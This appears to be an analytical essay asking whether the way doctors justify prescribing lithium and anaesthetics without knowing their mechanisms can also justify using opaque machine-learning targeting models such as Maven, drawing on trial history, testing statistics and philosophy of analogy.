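# Prescribing drugs with unknown mechanisms as an analogy for using opaque targeting models

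## The comparison and the concepts it needs

Doctors may prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody has established how. By the same reasoning, commanders may use an opaque machine-learning model to help select targets for lethal force, provided tests show that it works.

The claim about lithium describes ordinary medical practice, and some medical ethicists, including Alex John London, have already extended it to AI that diagnoses disease. Extending it from diagnosis to targeting is a considerably bigger step. A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can see every number inside it. A targeting model is any learned model that detects, classifies, nominates or ranks possible targets, whether it advises people or steers a weapon.

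Several kinds of official have to judge the claim. Lawyers who review new weapons must decide whether their forces can lawfully use a system. Testers must say what conclusions a set of results supports. Commanders judge the claim last and have the least time to do so. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) summarises US doctrine, which calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Legislators decide how much testing to demand and pay for. The US Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team for military AI in its defence act for fiscal year 2026, but by August the Pentagon had missed both deadlines and set up neither.

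### The models in question

Four kinds of targeting model fall under the claim, and they leave people very different amounts of room to catch a mistake.

Object detectors are computer-vision models that search images. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, uses them to process live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. An analyst can then accept or reject the label.

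Other models nominate people by scoring everyone in a population from records about them and listing the high scorers. Israel's Lavender system flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to a +972 Magazine investigation that Kane and Chaudhry cite. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting. This kind of model has to identify a person's status correctly, and that status isn't visible in a photograph.

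Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can rank targets. Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, rank them by strategic importance, and get an updated list based on damage reports minutes after a strike. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which would not lift its limits on military use, and has recruited other suppliers.

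Terminal guidance is the steering of a missile or drone over the last stretch of its flight. An onboard model matches the camera's picture to the target, often because jamming may cut the link to the operator. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person must still act for it to select a target or to engage one, and autonomous if it can do both alone. A weapon that follows the one truck an operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that picks a truck out of a convoy is autonomous. In both cases, nobody reviews the model's last output before the weapon hits.

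Maven gives the best public picture of scale. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the Department of War's briefing transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. By 6 April the total had passed 13,000, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. These figures count strikes, and it is uncertain how many began with a model's suggestion. Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that the system suggested hundreds. Caine said that the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning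 against that set of targets, so planners had probably listed many of the sites long before. The number of users is clearer. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025, as CSIS notes, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 for September 2026. In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

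### Why the models are opaque

Most of these models are neural networks, which take in an image as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. After many layers, the network outputs a score, such as 0.93 for "missile launcher". A training program, not an engineer, sets the parameters. It compares the network's scores with the right answers on a large set of labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

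An engineer can therefore print out every parameter and still not know what in the image produced the 0.93. It may have been the launch tube, the tyre tracks, or the kind of desert where most launchers in the training images stood. Researchers can trace parts of the computation in some networks, but rarely well enough to vouch for a particular output.

Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity and an easier one to solve, since a contract can require a company to hand over its model's parameters, but disclosing the parameters does not make them understandable. Lithium is a fair comparison in this respect. It is a chemical element, so its composition is fully known, but pharmacologists do not know how the salt affects a patient's mood.

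### The vocabulary of testing

That missing route is the drug's mechanism of action, the chain of causes that produces its effect. When the mechanism is unknown, the case for prescribing rests on empirical validation, meaning evidence from measured results rather than from an account of how the drug works. The strongest evidence of this kind usually comes from a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the drug or to an alternative, so that doctors can attribute a difference in outcome to the drug. Regulators then approve the drug for an indication, which is a particular condition in particular patients. For a model, the indication is the task and setting in which it was tested. Use outside the indication is called off-label use. Once a drug is on the market, regulators and manufacturers keep collecting reports of harm, which is called surveillance after approval.

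Some further terms from diagnostic testing apply directly to targeting models. Suppose a blood test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which is the share of ill people it flags, and a specificity of 95 per cent, which is the share of healthy people it clears. A specialist clinic gives the test to 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 are ill, so the prevalence, or the share of real cases in the group, is 20 per cent. The test flags 1,800 of the ill patients and 400 of the healthy ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is therefore 82 per cent.

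Now a health service offers the same test to 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 are ill. The test flags 90 of them, along with 495 healthy people. The positive predictive value has dropped to 15 per cent, and nothing about the test has changed. In general,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

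A model that scans a whole province for a handful of launchers is in the same position as the public screening programme, regardless of its score on a test set in which a third of the images contained a launcher.

The example held sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they change too. External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for other people, places and times. For a learned model, the usual threat to it is distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train or test the model and the data it processes in use. A change in prevalence is one such shift. A new scanner, a different season or new camouflage is another, and may lower the sensitivity itself. Crootof recounts that in the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. It trained them on its own tanks, which ran on diesel, while the German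 ones ran on gasoline. The dogs might well have passed any test at the training ground, but on the battlefield they ran toward the familiar smell of diesel.

All of these percentages depend on a ground truth, the correct answer against which testers score each output. Medicine often has a good one, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease. In targeting, the ground truth is frequently another analyst's judgement or a database entry. The most cited accuracy figures for Maven come from evaluations that Kane and Chaudhry report, in which it scored 60 per cent and human analysts scored 84 per cent. Even these figures measure the identification of objects, and a correctly identified truck may still be an unlawful target.

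The ground truth used to test a targeting model can also be out of date. On the first day of the war in Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 people, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026). Klare summarises a preliminary military assessment, which found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been civilian. Accounts differ on whether over-reliance on AI contributed, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Either way, a test that used those maps as ground truth would have marked a model correct for labelling the school a military site.

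### How to test an argument from analogy

In an argument from analogy, we reason that because two things are alike in certain known respects, a further feature of one plausibly belongs to the other too. Here the further feature is that people are permitted to use the thing without understanding it. We cannot assess such an argument by counting similarities, because a similarity may have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody would infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

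In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out an argument by analogy as a table with a column for each case. The rows show similarities between the cases, and the columns show how the features within each case are related. Hesse required those relations to be causal and the cases to have some observable likeness. She also rejected an analogy if an essential feature of the familiar case was found to be missing from the new one. Critics found this too strict. Benjamin Franklin made a good argument from laboratory sparks to lightning based on a dozen shared properties, though no known cause linked them to the property he wanted to predict. It is also impossible to say which features are essential without knowing what conclusion the analogy is meant to support.

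Paul Bartha's 2010 account fixes that. He requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over to the new case. The same connection must also be able to hold in the new case. It can't if there is a critical disanalogy, which is a difference in something the connection depends on. The connection can be causal, but it can also be a mathematical proof or, as in the lithium argument, a justification.

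Courts reason this way about duties. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle, partly because the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Judges later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. They would not extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, who had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects. His chance to inspect it decided the case, even though a crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does.

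The strength of the conclusion that the analogy has to support also matters. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, as only morphine had done before, and he guessed that it might dull pain as morphine does. He was right, but the resemblance led only to a series of tests, on animals and eventually on people. Concluding that a targeting model is worth testing would be equally modest, but concluding that we may use it to select people to kill would be a stronger claim.

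For lithium and targeting models, then, the fact that both are opaque settles very little. No doctor prescribes lithium because its mechanism is unknown. The permission must come from other features of medical practice, and each of those needs a counterpart in the military case. The likely candidates are these:

| Feature that may support the permission in medicine | What would have to hold for a targeting model |
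|---|---|
| Trials measured what matters to patients, such as relapse | Tests scored the model against the true status of targets |
| Doctors treat patients like those in the trials | Places, sensors and objects in use are like those in the tests |
| The illness does not change in order to defeat the drug | The enemy cannot easily change what the model receives |
| People other than the maker check the results, and reports of harm come in | Independent testers check the model, and someone looks for wrongful strikes |
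| The patient who bears the risk also stands to benefit, and agrees to it | The people at risk have some comparable protection |

Some rows may matter less than they seem to. Consent is one example, since doctors treat unconscious patients who have not agreed to anything. A gap in the right-hand column is a critical disanalogy only if the medical permission depended on the missing feature and nothing in military practice serves the same purpose. If the analogy fails, using the model could still be permissible, but its defenders would need an argument that does not depend on the comparison with lithium.

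The lithium comparison is newer than others that people have applied to military AI. Crootof examined four older ones for autonomous weapons and found that each misleads on some trait that matters to the law. Calling such a system a weapon understates its capacity for independent action, while calling it a combatant overstates that capacity, since its owners can rewrite it or switch it to a mode in which a person decides. The comparison with child soldiers fails because the law on them exists to protect children, and a machine needs no such protection. She thinks animals are the closest match, but there is hardly any law on animal combatants to borrow. The choice of comparison can determine in advance whether a system is judged lawful. Under the law of weapons, a system passes if forces can use it lawfully. If lawyers treat it as a combatant, it must itself distinguish soldiers from civilians,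 which it could not do in 2018. Crootof observed that supporters and opponents of a ban both switched between these two comparisons as it suited them.

Her other complaint is that familiar analogies suggest a single, self-contained object, when the real system may be a network of sensors, software and people. This applies especially to lithium, because a drug is self-contained. According to CSIS, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has drawn on more since, and its language model is due to be replaced. The results of a lithium carbonate trial apply to next year's tablets because those contain the same salt. Before anyone relies on Maven's test results, somebody has to show that the system in use is still the one that passed.

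## Find out what justifies prescribing lithium and anaesthetics

Doctors who give lithium or general anaesthetics today rely on monitoring and considerable partial knowledge of what the drugs do in the body, as well as on trial evidence. Both came into use before anyone had run a controlled trial of them. The argument from lithium is based on the premise that doctors prescribe some drugs on trial evidence alone. Regulators approve drugs on roughly that basis, but the premise leaves out much of what makes prescribing them reasonable.

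### Lithium: from ten patients to randomised trials

In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxin in the body caused mania. According to Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025) in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, he injected guinea pigs with urine from manic patients and found it unusually poisonous. He blamed compounds called urates, gave the animals lithium urate, and saw them become calm. Lithium carbonate had the same effect. After taking lithium himself to check its safety, he began treating patients on 29 March 1948. He treated ten patients with mania, six with schizophrenia and three with melancholia, without a comparison group. Schioldann, in *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry*, writes that all the manic patients improved within a couple of weeks and that symptoms returned in those who stopped taking lithium. But *British contributions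 to the therapeutic use of John Cade's lithium* reports that two of the ten responded only partly and briefly.

Cade's reasoning was mostly wrong. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the theories that led Cade to lithium "completely false". Schioldann reports that Mogens Schou, the Danish psychiatrist who took up lithium after Cade, believed the guinea pigs were lethargic because Cade had poisoned them. The clinical result was still hard to dismiss, because Cade's first patient had been manic for five years, and mania that has lasted that long seldom clears up on its own within weeks.

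But most manic episodes end by themselves, so Schou wanted a stricter test. In 1954 he and his colleagues reported on 38 manic patients. Some were given lithium openly. The others were switched between lithium and a placebo every 14 days, and neither the patients nor the raters were told which they were getting. Lees, in *Lithium*, describes this as the first attempt at a randomised controlled trial in psychiatry. Fourteen patients clearly improved, 18 possibly did, and six did not. Some of the 18 had improved a great deal, but the investigators could not rule out a natural recovery.

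Showing that lithium prevents episodes is harder still, because relapses in bipolar disorder come irregularly and no doctor can observe a relapse that didn't happen. When Schou and Poul Baastrup reported in the 1960s that patients on lithium relapsed less often, the British psychiatrists Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd called their methods shoddy, and most psychiatrists in Britain held back from prescribing it until the mid-1970s. The United States licensed lithium for mania in 1970. Larger randomised trials of prevention followed, many of them designed to test a newer drug, either an anticonvulsant (valproate or lamotrigine) or the antipsychotic quetiapine.

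| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Follow-up | Result for lithium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prien, 1973 | 205 | Placebo | 2 years | Fewer relapses than on placebo |
| Bowden, 2000 | 372 | Placebo; valproate | 1 year | No better than placebo on most measures |
| Calabrese, 2003 | 463 | Placebo; lamotrigine | 1 year | Longer until relapse than on placebo |
| BALANCE, 2010 | 330 | Valproate; both drugs together | Up to 2 years | 59% needed new treatment, against 69% on valproate |
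| Weisler, 2011 | 1,172 | Placebo; quetiapine | Up to 2 years | Longer until relapse than on placebo |

*Lithium for prevention of mood episodes in bipolar disorders* (Severus, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) pooled seven placebo-controlled trials with 1,580 participants. Patients on lithium had about two thirds the risk of a new mood episode compared with those on placebo (risk ratio 0.66, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). The effect was strong for mania and uncertain for depression, and patients on lithium were a third more likely to drop out for reasons other than a mood episode. According to *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders*, a Cochrane review put the risk of relapse within a year at 36 per cent on lithium and 61 per cent on placebo. On those figures, doctors have to treat four people for a year to prevent one from relapsing.

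These trials have weaknesses. Stopping lithium abruptly can set off an episode, so a trial that takes patients who are stable on lithium and switches half of them to placebo may overstate the drug's benefit. Severus and colleagues left out trials of that design, although they kept Prien's, in which patients had also taken lithium before randomisation. *Lithium plus valproate combination therapy versus monotherapy for relapse prevention* (2010) describes BALANCE, a trial in which patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking. Psychiatrists also disagree about whether lithium is the best drug available. *Why is lithium [not] the drug of choice for bipolar disorder?* cites 21 randomised trials of maintenance treatment with lithium, far more than for any other drug, while Belmaker thinks that several other drugs work about as well. The analogy with targeting models only requires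 that lithium work better than placebo, which Belmaker accepts.

### What doctors know about lithium, and what they don't

A slight excess of lithium is dangerous. According to the December 2018 version of the FDA-approved lithium label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, doctors treating acute mania aim for 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre of serum, and concentrations of 1.5 or more are toxic. Severe poisoning can cause seizures, coma and death, and has no specific antidote. Doctors therefore check patients' kidneys and thyroid before the first dose and measure the lithium level in their blood after three days, then regularly until they are stable. They measure it again if a patient changes dose, starts certain other drugs, falls ill, or starts or stops strenuous exercise. The label also warns doctors not to rely on the blood level alone, because some patients show signs of poisoning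 within the normal range.

Doctors can plan these checks because they understand part of how lithium behaves in the body. The body doesn't break it down. The kidneys excrete half of it within about 18 to 36 hours, but they retain more when the body is short of salt or water. This helps explain a wave of fatal poisonings in the 1940s, after cardiologists recommended lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to heart patients who had to avoid ordinary salt. The patients were taking unmeasured doses of lithium while on a diet that makes the body retain it.

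Two explanations of how lithium steadies mood have attracted the most research. The first is that lithium quietens overactive nerve cells by blocking an enzyme that recycles inositol, a molecule cells use in signalling. Lithium does affect this enzyme at the concentrations found in patients' blood. But Belmaker's laboratory reported in 2020 that ebselen, a compound that blocks the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key animal tests. The second explanation is that lithium works by inhibiting GSK-3, an enzyme involved in many processes inside cells. But lithium inhibits GSK-3 only at or above the top of the therapeutic range, so this effect may have more to do with lithium's toxicity than with its benefits. A genetic study of 40,000 people with bipolar disorder also found no common variant of the gene for GSK-3β, one form of the enzyme, that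 raised the risk of the illness.

Specialists weigh this evidence differently. Sakrajda and Rybakowski see many studies converging on these two enzymes, though they agree that the mechanism is not fully established. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* lists GSK-3β inhibition as one of lithium's key mechanisms. Belmaker is more sceptical. He points out that each decade's researchers found that lithium affected whichever biochemical system was then in fashion, and that none of these findings has produced a new treatment. He concludes that, without a known mechanism, doctors have no laboratory test to predict who will respond, and chemists have no rational way to design a better lithium.

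### General anaesthetics

Surgeons didn't need statistics to show that ether worked, because its effect was too large and too quick to be explained by chance or natural recovery. Before ether, patients screamed and struggled during surgery. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave it to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston before a surgeon removed a tumour from the man's neck, and surgeons on both sides of the Atlantic were using it within months.

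The first general theory of how anaesthetics work came around 1900, when Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. Anaesthetists now measure potency by the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, which is the concentration in the lungs that stops half of patients from moving when a surgeon makes an incision. The correlation then takes a simple form:

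$$\text{MAC} \times \lambda_{\text{oil/gas}} \approx \text{constant}$$

λ is the oil/gas partition coefficient, the ratio of the drug's concentration in oil to its concentration in the gas above it. Halothane has a MAC of about 0.75 per cent of an atmosphere and a λ of about 224. Nitrous oxide has a MAC of about 104 per cent and a λ of about 1.4. Halothane is therefore about 140 times as potent, yet multiplying MAC by λ gives similar results for the two drugs, 1.7 and 1.5 atmospheres. Since cell membranes consist largely of fatty molecules, Meyer and Overton's finding suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the membranes of nerve cells and disturbing them.

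In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics inhibit a firefly enzyme that contains no fat, and that the more potent anaesthetics inhibit it more strongly. Researchers turned to proteins, especially the GABA-A receptor, a channel in nerve cells that reduces their activity when it opens. *General anesthetic modulation of a pentameric ligand-gated ion channel explored with simulations* describes the receptor's family of channels as the main target of general anaesthetics. But most of the drugs also bind to several other receptors, and *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* argues that it is very unlikely that only one of these interactions matters.

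The membrane theory also remains open. A standard objection is that anaesthetics at clinical doses alter membranes too little to affect the channels in them. In *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity*, Jepson, Jin and colleagues (2025) tracked single molecules and found that clinical concentrations make membranes measurably more fluid. Stronger drugs had a larger effect, and the effect reversed when the drug was gone. This weakens the objection but doesn't prove that the change causes unconsciousness. Jepson and colleagues still call the mechanism of general anaesthesia a mystery.

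Anaesthetists can work without knowing how the drug works because they can observe its effects. The minimum alveolar concentration (MAC) gives them a starting dose, but it is an average, so they adjust the dose to each patient while monitoring blood pressure, heart rhythm, blood oxygen and the concentration of anaesthetic in each breath. If blood pressure falls too far, they turn the vaporiser down and the patient begins to recover within minutes. An error in the starting dose therefore seldom does lasting harm.

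Errors become more common when the signs are hidden. Surgeons often need the patient's muscles relaxed, and the drugs that do this also prevent the patient from moving or speaking. A national audit in the UK and Ireland, published in 2014, estimated that patients reported having been awake in about one in 8,000 operations with a muscle relaxant and about one in 136,000 without. The operations differed in other ways, so the relaxant may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect a gap in this direction if safety in anaesthesia depends largely on observing the patient.

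### What the law requires

Since 1962, US law has required the maker of a new drug to provide "substantial evidence" that it is effective, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The regulations accept several kinds of control, including a placebo, another treatment and, in special circumstances, past records of similar patients. They list general anaesthetics as an example of drugs for which past records may suffice, because their effect is self-evident.

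The law does not require the manufacturer to explain how the drug works. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, every label must have a heading for the mechanism of action. If the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer only has to state that under the heading, as on the lithium label, which has one sentence about it. Even with an excellent account of the mechanism, a manufacturer cannot normally sell a drug without controlled trials. Under an exception for serious diseases, the FDA may approve a drug because it improves a marker, such as the size of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Knowledge of the mechanism helps the agency judge whether the marker is reasonably likely to do so, and the agency can require further trials to confirm the benefit.

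### When a plausible mechanism misled doctors

Regulators have good reason to put trials first. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s cardiologists therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators first gave each patient the drugs openly and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the supposed mechanism worked in everyone randomised. Of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, 63 died within an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs could also provoke fatal rhythms in a damaged heart.

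Radical mastectomy lasted much longer on a mistaken theory. From the 1890s, surgeons subjected generations of women to a disfiguring operation that removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes of the armpit. They believed that cancer spread outward from the tumour in an orderly way and that a wider cut would catch it. In 1971 the American surgeon Bernard Fisher and his colleagues began to assign 1,665 women to the radical operation or to less extensive ones. After 25 years they found no significant difference in survival.

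The third case is beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. People who ate more fruit and vegetables containing it had less lung cancer, and laboratory work suggested that it protected cells from damage. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) gave 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers either beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, in January 1996, because the people on the supplements had 28 per cent more lung cancer and 17 per cent more deaths than those on the placebo.

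Defenders of opaque diagnostic AI have cited cases like these to show that a good explanation is worth less than a good trial. The cases do show that an explanation can't replace a trial. In the CARET case, however, statistics supported the theory too. The missing evidence was a randomised comparison of cancers and deaths. CAST is a warning about measurement as much as about mechanisms, because a trial that counted only extra heartbeats would have made the drugs look successful.

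### The case for asking about mechanism

Some philosophers think medicine relies on mechanisms more than these stories suggest. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the supposed cause changes how often the effect occurs and evidence that a mechanism connects them. A correlation alone may be due to chance, bias or a common cause, and a mechanism alone may be too weak to matter or may be cancelled out by another, as happened in CAST.

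The history of medicine gives them some support. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Most of his colleagues were not persuaded, partly because nobody yet knew that germs could carry disease. In a randomised trial in 2000, Leonard Leibovici split the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier, and had someone pray for one group. That group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Leibovici published the result to make a point about method. Almost nobody believes the result, because readers know of no way a prayer could shorten a fever that ended years before. They are judging the trial by their beliefs about mechanisms.

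Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, replied in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011) that well-controlled studies can establish that a treatment works even when nobody knows the mechanism. The standard example is aspirin, which Bayer began selling in 1899. Doctors prescribed it for pain for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation. Howick thinks reasoning from mechanisms still deserves weight when the known chain of causes is close to complete, which is rare in medicine.

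Much of this dispute depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. Russo and Williamson's thesis requires reason to think that some mechanism exists, but not knowledge of its details. Phyllis Illari and Williamson have pointed out that a trial can provide this reason. If several large randomised trials agree, and the investigators have excluded chance and bias, then something in the drug must be producing the effect. Read this way, the thesis is compatible with prescribing lithium, which reaches the brain, alters several enzymes there, and has effects that depend on the dose. This reading makes the thesis much less demanding, but it still rules out relying on a single surprising result that conflicts with everything else we know, such as Leibovici's.

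Knowledge of mechanism matters most when doctors want to treat patients unlike those in the trials. Expecting the same result assumes that the new patients share whatever made the drug work, which is difficult to check without knowing what that was. The philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out a circularity here, since if we already knew the whole mechanism in the new patients, we would hardly need the trial. He proposed comparing only the steps at which the two groups are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice, because mice break down its dangerous product more effectively. Toxicologists can check that one step in humans, who turn out to resemble rats.

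Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that mechanisms are no more reliable for this purpose than for any other, since our knowledge of them is just as incomplete. Their objection is reasonable, and regulators seem to have taken a middle course. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) allows a drug to be approved for children based on trials in adults if there are additional data, for example on how children's bodies absorb and clear the drug. If too few people over 65 took part in the trials to show whether they respond differently, the label must state this.

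Lithium's approval for children aged seven and over relied on both kinds of evidence. In an eight-week trial, 81 young patients took lithium or a placebo, and those on lithium improved by 5.5 points more on a scale of manic symptoms. A separate study of 39 patients measured how fast they cleared lithium from the blood and showed that those under 30 kilograms needed a lower dose. Researchers could work this out without knowing how lithium steadies mood, but they had to know which bodily process would differ between a small child and an adult, and to measure it.

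### The features that carry the justification

Seven features of medical practice justify doctors in using drugs whose mechanism is unknown. How much each feature matters varies by drug. The case for lithium depends heavily on trials, because nobody can see a prevented relapse, while the case for anaesthetics depends more on monitoring.

1. Trials in the relevant population. Investigators compared the drug with an alternative in patients like those whom doctors now treat, and they counted outcomes that matter, such as relapses and deaths.
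2. A fixed dose and indication. The trial result applies to a known quantity of an unchanging substance, taken for a particular condition. Lithium helped manic patients at measured doses and killed heart patients who sprinkled it on their food.
3. Stable biology. Human kidneys will handle lithium next year much as they do now. Bacteria, by contrast, evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors cannot rely indefinitely on old antibiotic trials.
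4. Monitoring. Blood tests or instruments show how the individual patient is responding, so the doctor doesn't have to trust the average result of a trial.
5. A chance to stop. An anaesthetist can reverse course within minutes. Lithium takes days to leave the body and can cause lasting kidney damage, which is why doctors test the kidneys throughout treatment.
6. Consent. Patients who are able to decide accept the risk for the sake of a benefit to themselves.
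7. Surveillance. The lithium label now describes a kidney disorder, nephrotic syndrome, on the basis of reports made after approval.

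## Set out the argument for opaque diagnostic AI and the objections to it

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors may rely on an opaque model to diagnose disease if careful tests show it is accurate, much as they prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works. He was answering people who wanted medical AI to explain its conclusions, a demand that goes back at least to 1983, when the computer scientist William Swartout wrote that a program giving medical advice should be able to justify it, as a human consultant would. London thought this standard suited fields such as structural engineering, where an engineer can calculate the load on each part of a bridge and tell the client why a beam has to be thicker, but doctors can rarely explain their decisions in this way.

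### London's argument

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work.
2. Where knowledge is patchy, the results of good trials are often more reliable than the theories that explain them. Besides radical mastectomy and beta-carotene, London cites high-dose chemotherapy with bone-marrow transplants for late-stage breast cancer. Doctors adopted it because of a plausible theory that turned out to be false.
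3. Clinicians' own judgement is opaque. Patients often differ from trial subjects in age or in their other illnesses, and doctors adjust for this by using associations that they have picked up from experience and cannot fully set out. Two equally qualified doctors may disagree about the same patient.
4. Less accurate diagnosis harms patients. It misses diseases that doctors could have treated and sends healthy people for tests they don't need.
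5. Being able to read a model may bring no benefit that makes up for this, because most models learn associations and not causes. One system linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance that a patient would return to hospital. Knowing about that link doesn't help a doctor to keep the patient well.
6. A general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones therefore costs lives. Unless someone can show a compensating benefit, London calls it a "lethal prejudice".

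This fairly modest conclusion rules out only a blanket preference. London would accept a less accurate model given good evidence that patients benefited in some other way. The examples of lithium and aspirin also support less of the argument than people tend to assume. They show that doctors use treatments they cannot explain, but they are not evidence of how doctors reach a diagnosis, so London needs the third premise to cover that.

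### The conditions he attached

London would allow an opaque model only for specific tasks on which researchers have measured its accuracy. He thought regulators should name the tasks for which a model is suitable, just as they approve a drug for an indication, and discourage other likely uses. Quotations of London often stop at "lethal prejudice" and leave out these conditions.

Developers should test the model on several datasets that reflect the range of settings in which doctors will use it, and should look for the limits beyond which it stops working. A prospective trial should follow, which enrols patients and follows them forward in time instead of using old records. It should compare the model with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. If people already do the same task, the trial should also measure how well they do it. Hospitals should keep auditing the model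 once it is in use, because clinical practice changes.

In one respect these conditions are stricter than US drug law, which often accepts a comparison with a placebo. They are also essential to the argument, because London favours good trials over theories in the second premise, and a high score on one set of stored images is not a good trial. Someone who says that a model "passed its tests" may mean only that it got such a score, and London's argument does not support using a model on that evidence alone.

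Two years before London, Scherer (2017) compared opaque AI to prescription drugs in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, an op-ed for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in the 1790s, nearly a century before anyone discovered viruses, and doctors today prescribe tricyclic antidepressants for both depression and nerve pain with only hypotheses about how they work. Scherer argued that we can accept this because drugs go through demanding tests, and concluded that developers should test opaque systems more extensively than earlier kinds of software. He expected the pressure to test to come from courts, since he thought an agency like the FDA would be impractical for AI, and he warned that the cost of testing would favour the largest companies.

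Scherer therefore treats opacity as a reason to demand more evidence. He was perhaps too confident that testing before sale would expose hidden dangers. The lithium label's warning about nephrotic syndrome came from reports after approval, which is a reason to take London's last condition seriously.

### The pneumonia model

Both sides of the debate cite a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who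 died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The researchers had also trained a program that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the care that was keeping them alive.

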